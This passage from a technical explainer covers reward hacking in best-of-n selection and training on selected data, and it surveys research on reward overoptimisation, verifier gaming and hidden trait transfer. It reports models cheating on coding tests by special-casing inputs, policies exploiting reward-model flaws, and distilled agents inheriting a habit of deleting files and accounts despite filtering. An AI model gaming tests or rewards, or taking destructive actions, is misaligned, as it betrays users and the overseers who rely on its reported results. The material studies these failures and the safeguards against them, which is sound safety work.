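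$$\frac{\text{variance of the gold reward}}{\text{variance of the gold reward} + \text{variance of the error}}.$$

If the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 2, the gold reward accounts for a fifth of the variance in the reward model's scores. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers then has an average gold reward of about 1.4. Selecting by the gold reward itself would achieve about the same average with eight answers.

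With normally distributed errors, the gold reward still rises with n, but other kinds of error can make it fall. Suppose a reward model scores 499 answers in 500 perfectly, but the remaining one has a flaw that adds 10 points to its score. Or suppose the flaw adds a widely varying amount, always at least 10 points, but more than 20 in half of cases and more than 1,000 in one case in 100. The table shows the average gold reward of the selected answer. A random answer averages 0.

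| n | Normal errors, SD of 1 | Rare flaw that adds 10 points | Rare flaw that adds a widely varying amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

With 100 answers, both reward models with rare flaws do better than the one with normal errors. With 1,000, most groups contain at least one answer that triggers the flaw, and that answer wins however bad it is. With 10,000, a group contains about 20 such answers. If the flaw always adds 10 points, the best of the 20 wins and quality recovers. If the number of points varies widely, the answer that gains the most points wins, and it is no better on average than a random answer.

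The last column is an example of heavy-tailed error, in which extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the effect of keeping only answers that score above a threshold, as that threshold rises. It assumes that the error is independent of the gold reward. If the error has a heavy tail and the gold reward a much lighter one, the average gold reward of the surviving answers eventually returns to the average for all answers. That average instead grows without limit if the error has a sufficiently light tail and the gold reward has no upper limit.

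The second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because it describes only what eventually happens as n grows. A flaw that always adds 10 points has the lightest possible kind of tail, yet in the table it cuts the gold reward by more than half between n = 100 and n = 1,000. The gold reward recovers by n = 10,000, but few developers will draw that many samples.

Independent errors can at worst cancel the benefit of selection. The selected answers will be worse than random ones only if the reward model overrates bad answers in particular. This is plausible, and Kwa and colleagues think errors are probably not independent in practice. For example, a reward model might learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and then give its highest scores to answers that are far too long.

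### Do real reward models have heavy-tailed errors?

Kwa and colleagues had no gold reward to compare against, so they looked at a reward model's scores instead of its errors. They generated 16,000 short texts with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret, but a policy rarely produces such strings.

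This is mildly encouraging for best-of-n. A heavy tail in the error would normally show up in the total score, so if the total has a light tail, the error probably does too. But 16,000 samples reveal little about flaws that occur once in a million answers, and the test covers one reward model on one policy's outputs. It also can't detect errors that depend on quality, and such errors can lower the gold reward even when their tails are light.

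### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward changes as n grows, using their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy trained on human demonstrations wrote the answers. For each n, they averaged the proxy and gold scores of the winning answers over many prompts.

The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain in gold reward under best-of-n closely follows

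$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ determines how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how strongly further selection pulls it down. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the original results, because many curves could fit those results and then diverge at larger n.

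The gain is largest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 answers.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The curve is fairly flat around its peak at 147 answers, so a developer doesn't need to find the best n exactly. Sampling 16 answers achieves 90% of the possible gain with about a ninth of the computation, and sampling 1,000 loses only 5% of that gain. By this formula, selection would beat a random choice until about 24 million answers. Wasted computation is therefore a more immediate reason than reward hacking to keep n small, at least for a reward model like this one.

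Larger proxies had a higher $\alpha$ and a lower $\beta$, and both changed smoothly with size. A small change in $\beta$ can move the peak a long way. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 147 answers to about 1,400 and raises the gain there from 1.00 to 1.25.

More training data also helped, but reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the results, while training four times on the same ones didn't. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, so overoptimisation didn't start sooner.

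Selection can be erratic on a single prompt, even if this is not visible in averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters is used to select among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Winning answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
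| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer, a sponge, is selected at n = 10, but worse answers are selected at larger n. The gold reward model also wrongly scores the pothole above the sponge, so an experiment with this design would count the move from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

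Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in average gold reward to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which features the proxy rewards, such as length, no longer correlate with quality. The rest of the gap between proxy and gold reward is present from the start, and they attribute it to ordinary noise of the kind shown in the first column of the earlier table.

### Is best-of-n safer than reinforcement learning?

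Gao and colleagues also trained policies against the same proxies with PPO. The gold reward again rose and fell, but followed a different formula:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ from those for best-of-n. Because $\log d$ grows more slowly than $d$, the gold reward under reinforcement learning declines more gradually and can peak much further from the reference policy.

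Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence from the reference policy is useful for tracking one method but shouldn't be used to compare different ones. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, such as starting answers with "Certainly" instead of "Sure", and every such change adds to the divergence. Best-of-n changes the probabilities of answers only according to their scores, so at a given KL divergence it has usually both gained more and overoptimised more. These differences don't show that reinforcement learning resists overoptimisation better, or that best-of-n is safer because it stays closer to the reference policy.

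The two methods look much more alike when we plot the gold reward against the proxy reward. Early on, PPO needed a larger rise in proxy reward to produce the same gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward. So in this experiment, a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have got better answers from PPO. The comparison used mostly default settings for PPO, and other settings might change the result.

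### How much selection the training data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate a larger n. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on how much. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from the reference policy, the average gain in gold reward is at most

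$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits. The best of $m$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, so the gain from choosing grows very slowly with the number of options. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. In this simplified model, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so even a perfect selector can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The limit on $K$ applies even if the selector has every gold reward, because the policy can't move far enough to make full use of them.

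$K$ should therefore grow with $\log M$. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, or roughly ten times as many samples per prompt. The bound predicts that the gain levels off once the data can't support more selection, but it doesn't predict that the gain falls. A fall happens when a reward model gives confident scores to answers poorly covered by its training data.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding new prompts as the dataset grew. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts, tried many values of n, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached.

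This peak grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation between the ten versions, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and no test could distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest proxy. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ comes from the larger proxies, where it fitted significantly better than $\log M$ when the labels were noise-free.

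The choice between the two formulas makes little practical difference. Suppose a developer who already has 300,000 comparisons collects another 300,000. The new data would add about 9% of the improvement that came from going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons under the $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula, and about 11% under the $\log M$ formula. Both gains are small, so the developer might do better to spend the money on a larger reward model or on comparisons of a different kind.

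Aouad and colleagues simulated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers, which gave similar curves. They didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning, so their results provide a good deal of evidence about selection but little about what PPO does when it finds answers outside the sample. They also found each peak by looking up the gold reward, which a developer can't do outside an experiment.

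### Tasks with known answers

Mathematics problems have known answers, so experiments on them don't need a reward model as the gold standard. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems and trained a verifier on solutions to them. They labelled each training solution by its final answer alone, so some solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct.

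When the policy and the verifier each had 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose as the number of sampled solutions increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger searches eventually find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They used 100 solutions in most experiments because that gave most of the benefit with modest computation. Selection still helped a lot in that range. On the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

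Another result from Cobbe and colleagues may explain why the verifier could be fooled. A large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier. They take this as a sign that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning. Such a cue can separate typical right solutions from typical wrong ones, but 3,000 solutions may include a wrong one that matches the cue perfectly.

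Developers can also test code by running it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies a procedure that generates programs until one passes a set of unit tests, then returns that program. The procedure doesn't rank the programs, so it can't favour the one with the largest error. But tests miss some bugs, so a program that passes may still be wrong.

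Suppose the tests pass every correct program and 10% of incorrect ones. A model that writes a correct program 30% of the time will also write an incorrect program that passes 7% of the time, so a passing program has an 81% chance of being correct. For a weaker model that is right 5% of the time, that chance is only 34%. Generating more programs raises the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct.

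Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. They used the original tests to select programs and a much larger set of hidden tests to check their correctness. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For several of these models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not have matched it with any number of samples.

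If a wrong program is no worse than no program, taking more samples here raises the net benefit until it levels off. The net benefit falls only if wrong programs do harm, for example through a security hole that nobody notices. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in one comparison, even with free computation.

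Failed attempts are evidence that a task is hard, so a program that passes the tests after several failures is less likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on figures from Llama 3.1 8B. The policy is right on 87% of attempts at the 58% of tasks that are easy, and on 13% of attempts at the 42% that are hard. A quarter of incorrect programs pass the tests. The probability that a task is hard rises from 42% to 83% after one failed attempt, and to 97% after two. On a hard task, a program that passes is correct only 37% of the time. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, sampling should stop after two failures. If it does ten times as much harm, it is better not to sample at all.

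The same reasoning applies to any system that keeps generating answers until one scores above a threshold. A developer should trust an answer that took 50 attempts less than one that passed on the first. The numbers will differ for current models and better tests, because these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and human-written tests for very short programs.

### What selection limits

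Best-of-n limits reward hacking most effectively when the exploit is rare. It makes an answer at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so if an exploit occurs once in a million samples, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times per million requests on average. PPO could make the same exploit the policy's usual answer.

Some exploits are so unlikely to be sampled that selection will never find them. Kwa and colleagues searched automatically for strings that the Starling reward model would score highest. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for text written by the Llama model. But the probability that Llama would write that string was about $e^{-1340}$, so no feasible number of samples would produce it.

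Selection offers much less protection against errors that affect ordinary answers. Suppose one answer in five has a confident tone, which the reward model overrates so much that these answers beat all others. Best-of-16 will then return a confident answer 97% of the time. Confident answers are already common under the reference policy, so staying close to it doesn't help. A small n doesn't help much either, since best-of-4 will still return one 59% of the time.

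The protection also depends on what the policy tends to write. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the original policy, but this limit gives little protection against exploits that were already likely. A policy that often writes answers designed to impress the grader would give best-of-n exploits to choose from in every group of samples. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which theirs were not.

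Mistakes in best-of-n sampling don't build up, because selecting a bad answer to one request leaves the policy unchanged for the next. They can build up once a developer trains the policy on the selected answers.

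## What happens when a model is trained on the selected data, and the process is repeated?

Suppose a reward model overrates answers that sound confident. With best-of-n, this error stops affecting the outputs when the developer turns selection off. If the developer instead trains the policy on the selected answers, the policy learns to sound confident on its first attempt, because training builds the reward model's error into the policy's weights.

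The policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so the habit can spread to prompts the reward model never scored. If the training prompts were mostly requests for travel advice, a confident tone may have done little harm, but the trained policy may use the same tone when someone asks whether two drugs are safe to take together. The reward model might have scored a cautious answer to that question higher, but it no longer selects the output the user sees.

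As with preference pairs, random errors mostly cancel out, so the habits that last are those the selected answers share, such as tone, layout or typical length.

### Repeated rounds of best-of-n

The effect of repetition is easy to calculate in an ideal case. Assume that training reproduces the best-of-n distribution exactly, the reward model stays fixed, and no two answers get the same score. Let $u$ be an answer's percentile under the original policy. After one round, the new policy's answers have the cumulative distribution $u^n$. The second round draws n answers from this new policy, and the best of them is at or below percentile $u$ only if all n are. The probability of that is $(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}$. After k rounds, the distribution is

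$$F_k(u) = u^{n^k},$$

which is the same as for best-of-$n^k$ from the original policy.

Three rounds of best-of-16 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-4,096. The developer draws only 48 answers per prompt but moves the policy by 7.3 nats, compared with 1.8 for a single round of best-of-16. BOND uses the same multiplication to imitate a large n with fewer samples.

The table combines this result with two earlier examples. One is the curve from Gao and colleagues with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, where the gold reward peaks at 147 answers. The other is a flaw that occurs in one answer in 500 and always gives that answer the highest score.

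| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward on the example curve | Share of answers with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 3% |
| 2 | 256 | 4.5 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 7.3 | 0.88 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 10.1 | 0.65 | over 99.9% |

One round of best-of-16 rarely turns up an answer that exploits the reward model's flaw, but after three rounds of selection and training, the policy usually gives such an answer. Each round can make an answer at most 16 times as likely, so three rounds can make it up to 4,096 times as likely.

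Fine-tuning copies the best-of-n distribution imperfectly, as the RAFT experiment showed, so each round usually achieves less than the formula implies. Answers also start to repeat as the policy narrows, and selection has no effect when all 16 samples are the same.

Some developers restart each round from the original weights, as Meta did for Llama 2. This keeps side effects of training from building up, but it doesn't undo the earlier selection, because the answers still come from the latest policy. In the ideal case, restarting makes no difference. To stop the effects of selection from compounding across rounds, a developer would have to sample answers from the original policy each time, or at least mix in answers from earlier rounds.

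Retraining the reward model can help more. If labellers compare answers from the latest policy and dislike the flaw, the new reward model learns to give it a low score, and the next round selects against it. Retraining doesn't fix errors that come from the labellers. If they prefer confident answers, every new reward model will learn to score confident answers highly.

### Loss of diversity

Repeated selection narrows the range of a policy's answers. In the ideal case, half of the answers come from the top 4% of the original distribution after one round, and from the top 0.02% after three. This narrowing is harmless if the reward model is right and the prompt has one good answer, but it leaves later rounds with less varied answers to select from.

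*B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that learned mathematics from its own solutions over nine rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right final answer. Diversity, measured as the share of distinct equations among the correct solutions, fell steeply. The model became more accurate on its first attempt, but the gains shrank with each round. The chance that at least one of many attempts was right rose at first, then fell until it was close to that of a model trained only on the original dataset.

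Diversity stopped declining when Zeng and colleagues added scores from a process reward model, a learned model that rates every step of a solution. They suggest that checking only the final answer favours one standard line of reasoning, while step-by-step scores also keep good solutions that use other reasoning. The result comes from one model and one subject, and a reward model with a strong stylistic bias could just as well narrow the answers further.

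### Overoptimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO leads to overoptimisation, even though it trains on a fixed set of pairs and so gives the policy no chance to search for answers that a reward model scores too highly.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. Each combination of model size and method was trained with seven values of $\beta$, the setting that controls how far the model can move from its starting point, and several versions were saved during one pass through the data. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

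With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. Policies with a small $\beta$ did best about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than the other two methods.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these results when the win rate replaces the gold reward. It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, the shape of Gao's curve for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for either formula, though it is good evidence that the win rate rises and then falls.

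Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO loss, which depends only on the two answers in each pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and two labellers disagree about which of the first two is better. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two answers equal probability, even if each gets almost nothing and nearly all the probability goes to the third answer, which nobody has judged. In an artificial task small enough to list every possible sequence, policies trained with all three methods put substantial probability on sequences that weren't in the data.

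More accurate labels on the same pairs would therefore not fully solve the problem. The problem is also hard to detect from training statistics. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranked correctly predicted the win rate, so a developer has to test new answers from several versions of the model.

People labeled the pairs in the main experiment. If a reward model labeled them instead, its errors would add to the weakness in the loss. The models are small by current standards, though a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on dialogue showed a similar pattern.

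### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented bias that selection passes on to a policy. Rafailov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which DPO models kept writing longer answers during training even after their win rate stopped improving. They also cite *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal and colleagues, among the work that links this increase in length to a bias in the preference data. If labellers tend to choose the longer answer, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and a policy trained on the answers it selects learns to write longer ones.

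Even a weak preference for length has a noticeable effect. Suppose answers to a prompt average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and their length has a correlation of 0.3 with the reward model's score. If both are normally distributed, the answers chosen by best-of-16 average 226 words. Three ideal rounds raise the average to 254 words. Some of the extra words may be useful, so the increase alone doesn't show how much of a gain in score is false.

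To stop the policy from exploiting length, Rafailov and colleagues penalised it when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty gave better results for answers of a given length. But the win rate still rose and then fell, so length can't have been the only feature the policy was exploiting, and the penalty may even have made the fall worse. When the policy stayed close to the reference policy, the model trained with the penalty did worse than the ordinary one.

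They also measured how well length alone predicted the policy's implicit reward. Length was the best predictor in the smallest model and in policies that had to stay close to the reference policy. They suggest that a model learns the simplest features first when it has little capacity or can't move far from the reference policy. If so, keeping a policy close to the reference won't protect a developer from length bias.

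### Traits that survive a filter

A filter usually judges one example at a time, but training picks up patterns across all of them. Several experiments have tested whether a behaviour survives after a filter removes every visible instance of it. They filtered with keyword lists, LLM judges and manual checks rather than learned reward models, so they are evidence about filtering in general.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on coding problems. Each prompt contained several tests, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by cheating, for instance by treating one input as a special case. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They used best-of-10 to find honest answers and removed any remaining cheats, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned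 the model on these examples without the instruction to cheat.

The fine-tuned model cheated more than the original on new problems of the same kind, although every program in its training data was honest. The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each program in that data. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. The model apparently learned to think about passing the tests without being told to, which sometimes led it to cheat.

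This happened only because the researchers generated answers with one prompt and trained with another. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, cheating fell. Training on the same 146 examples also reduced cheating in GPT-4.1, which cheated often to begin with, but leaving the instruction in reduced it more. The researchers didn't try training on the programs without the reasoning, which would be the clearest test of their explanation. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

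Other traits survive in data in ways that a reader would not notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that a copy of the model trained on these numbers named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before training.

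Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase statements about unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. An LLM judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any related to dolphins. A copy of the model trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a model with no favourite animal. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the effect was still 18.1 points. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles but less than 4 for elephants, wolves and owls.

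The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. After training on numbers from a model with a preference for wolves, a Qwen model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training and 12.9% when it was empty, compared with 8.9% originally. Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether LoRA explains the results with GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

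Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a potentially harmful habit, rather than a favourite animal, in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (the teacher) to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 short plans for tasks that didn't require deleting anything. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns such as "remove" or "wipe". They then trained a fresh copy of the original model (the student) on the remaining plans.

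| Model | Chose a destructive action first in a one-step plan | Destroyed something when it could investigate first |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to take reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher trained to delete | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The middle row shows how much of the change comes from training on short, decisive plans of any kind. Most of the effect remains after subtracting that amount. But results varied widely between training runs. The 35.5% average comes from three runs with first-action rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The students also mostly followed explicit instructions not to destroy anything. Dang and colleagues used LoRA, so it is unclear whether the behavior would persist under ordinary fine-tuning.

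This kind of transfer adds little when a model trains on its own answers, since the model already has the traits in question. It matters more when a developer restarts from the original weights and trains on answers from a later version, because the new model could inherit the later version's traits through those answers.

Filters also miss some bad examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking, then ran reinforcement learning with a reward that the models could cheat. Most models didn't learn to cheat without the fine-tuning, but those few hacking examples made cheating much more likely. In datasets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% hacking, a higher share led to earlier and more frequent cheating.

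The *Countdown-Code* result seems to conflict with the finding that reinforcement learning repaired models trained on corrupted mathematics. The reward probably explains the difference. Wrong answers received no reward in the mathematics experiment, so training removed the bad behavior, whereas cheating was rewarded in *Countdown-Code*, so training strengthened it. A developer who plans to run reinforcement learning after fine-tuning therefore can't assume it will remove behavior learned from examples that a filter missed.

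### Inspecting the data before training

One clear advantage of selection over reinforcement learning is that it produces a fixed dataset, which a developer can read, deduplicate and correct before training on it, as Meta did for Llama 3. In a reinforcement learning run, the policy has usually trained on an unwanted pattern by the time the developer notices it.

The developer also has the answers that the reward model rejected, and can compare them with the selected ones to see what the reward model favours. If the selected answers average 226 words and the full set averages 200, the developer can see the preference for longer answers before training starts. The developer can repeat the comparison in each round and stop if the gap keeps growing.

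Inspection works best for faults that people can see. In the coding experiment, the researchers searched the 146 examples for words such as "incorrect" and "test" and found two or three cheats that the LLM judge had missed. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of examples this closely. The suspicious reasoning was also visible in the examples, but the filter only checked whether the programs cheated.

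Reading individual examples does little to guard against a hidden trait. When Dang and colleagues added an LLM judge to their keyword filter, the judge removed one plan out of 1,200, and the students were no safer. The keyword filter's rejection rate was more informative. It was between 39% and 84% for plans from the teacher trained to delete, and less than 1% for plans from the other teachers. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter may have helped pass on the habit of deleting, because the teacher's tendencies affected which tasks remained after filtering. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models passed on the habit even when the filter kept most of their plans.

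*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites new methods for finding the parts of a harmless-looking dataset that carry a hidden trait, so inspection may improve. For now, a high rejection rate is a reason to distrust both the model that wrote the data and the examples that passed.

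## Which safeguards reduce reward hacking in selection?

Inspecting the selected data catches errors only after the reward model has made them. Developers can also act earlier by combining several reward models, limiting how strongly selection depends on the scores, penalising unfamiliar answers, or retraining the reward model.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores every answer with several reward models. The developer can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If only one model overrates a bad answer, the other scores can keep it from being selected.

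This works only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose each of $k$ reward models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average score then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

In an earlier example, the gold reward had a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model's error a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how an ensemble would change the average gold reward of the best of 1,000 answers in that example.

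| Number of reward models | Unrelated errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 3.2 | 1.9 |

When reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models achieves most of the possible improvement, and adding more hardly helps. Shared errors also limit the benefit of using the lowest score. If three reward models each overrate one in 500 answers independently, all three overrate the same answer only once in 125 million, but if they share the flaw that causes the error, this happens once in 500.

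Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) presented ensembles of reward models as a partial remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Shared errors would explain why some hacking remains. Training each member with a different random seed can average out some noise, but members trained on the same comparisons will all learn the labellers' preference for confident answers. Using different labellers or different base models makes the members' errors more likely to differ.

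Training an ensemble also takes a lot of resources. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) calls ensembles impractical because a good reward model takes about as many resources to train as a language model, and developers usually train only one for each domain.

### Limiting how far selection trusts the scores

In best-of-n, n controls both how many good answers are available and how much the reward model's rare errors matter. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that controls the two effects separately.

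Their analysis considers one prompt at a time and assumes that the proxy and gold rewards lie in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. It measures the reward model's error over the answers that the reference policy normally gives:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(r_{\text{proxy}}(y) - r_{\text{gold}}(y))^2\big].$$

A small $\varepsilon$ still allows large errors on rare answers. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, so the average squared error over the selected answers can be as high as $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average error as high as $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the limit on the average error is 0.2 for n = 16. For n = 400 it is 1.0, which is the whole range of the scores, so it no longer guarantees anything.

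Huang and colleagues prove that the loss from best-of-n can grow with $\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case. As a simple example of the danger, suppose one answer in 400 is worthless but scores 1, and the reward model scores all the others correctly, below 1. This reward model has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. Best-of-16 returns a worthless answer 4% of the time, best-of-400 63% of the time, and best-of-2,000 more than 99% of the time.

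The analysis also depends on how often the reference policy gives good answers. Let $\pi^*$ be a better policy that the developer would like to match. Its coverage is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

A high $C$ means that the reference policy rarely writes good answers. For example, if $\pi^*$ always gives a particular correct proof that the reference policy writes 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that no method of sampling and scoring can guarantee a gold reward within $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ of $\pi^*$'s in every case. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gap is 0.025.

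Their rule, InferenceTimePessimism, has a second setting, $\beta$, which controls how far to trust the reward model. The rule first draws n answers and finds the cut-off $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(0, \frac{r_i - \lambda}{\beta}\right) = 1.$$

Each term in the sum is the weight of one answer. The rule then goes through a second set of answers in order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns an extra answer without any selection. The table gives the weights for four answers.

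| Score | Weight at $\beta$ = 0.1 (cut-off 0.6) | Weight at $\beta$ = 0.5 (cut-off 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the rule returns the first answer three times as often as the second and never returns the other two. At $\beta = 0.5$, its choices are spread more evenly.

The weight is approximately the factor by which the rule multiplies an answer's probability. With scores between 0 and 1, the weight can't exceed $1 + 1/\beta$, or 11 at $\beta = 0.1$, no matter how many answers the developer draws. The worthless answer occurs once in 400 samples, so in the ideal case the rule would return it less than 3% of the time.

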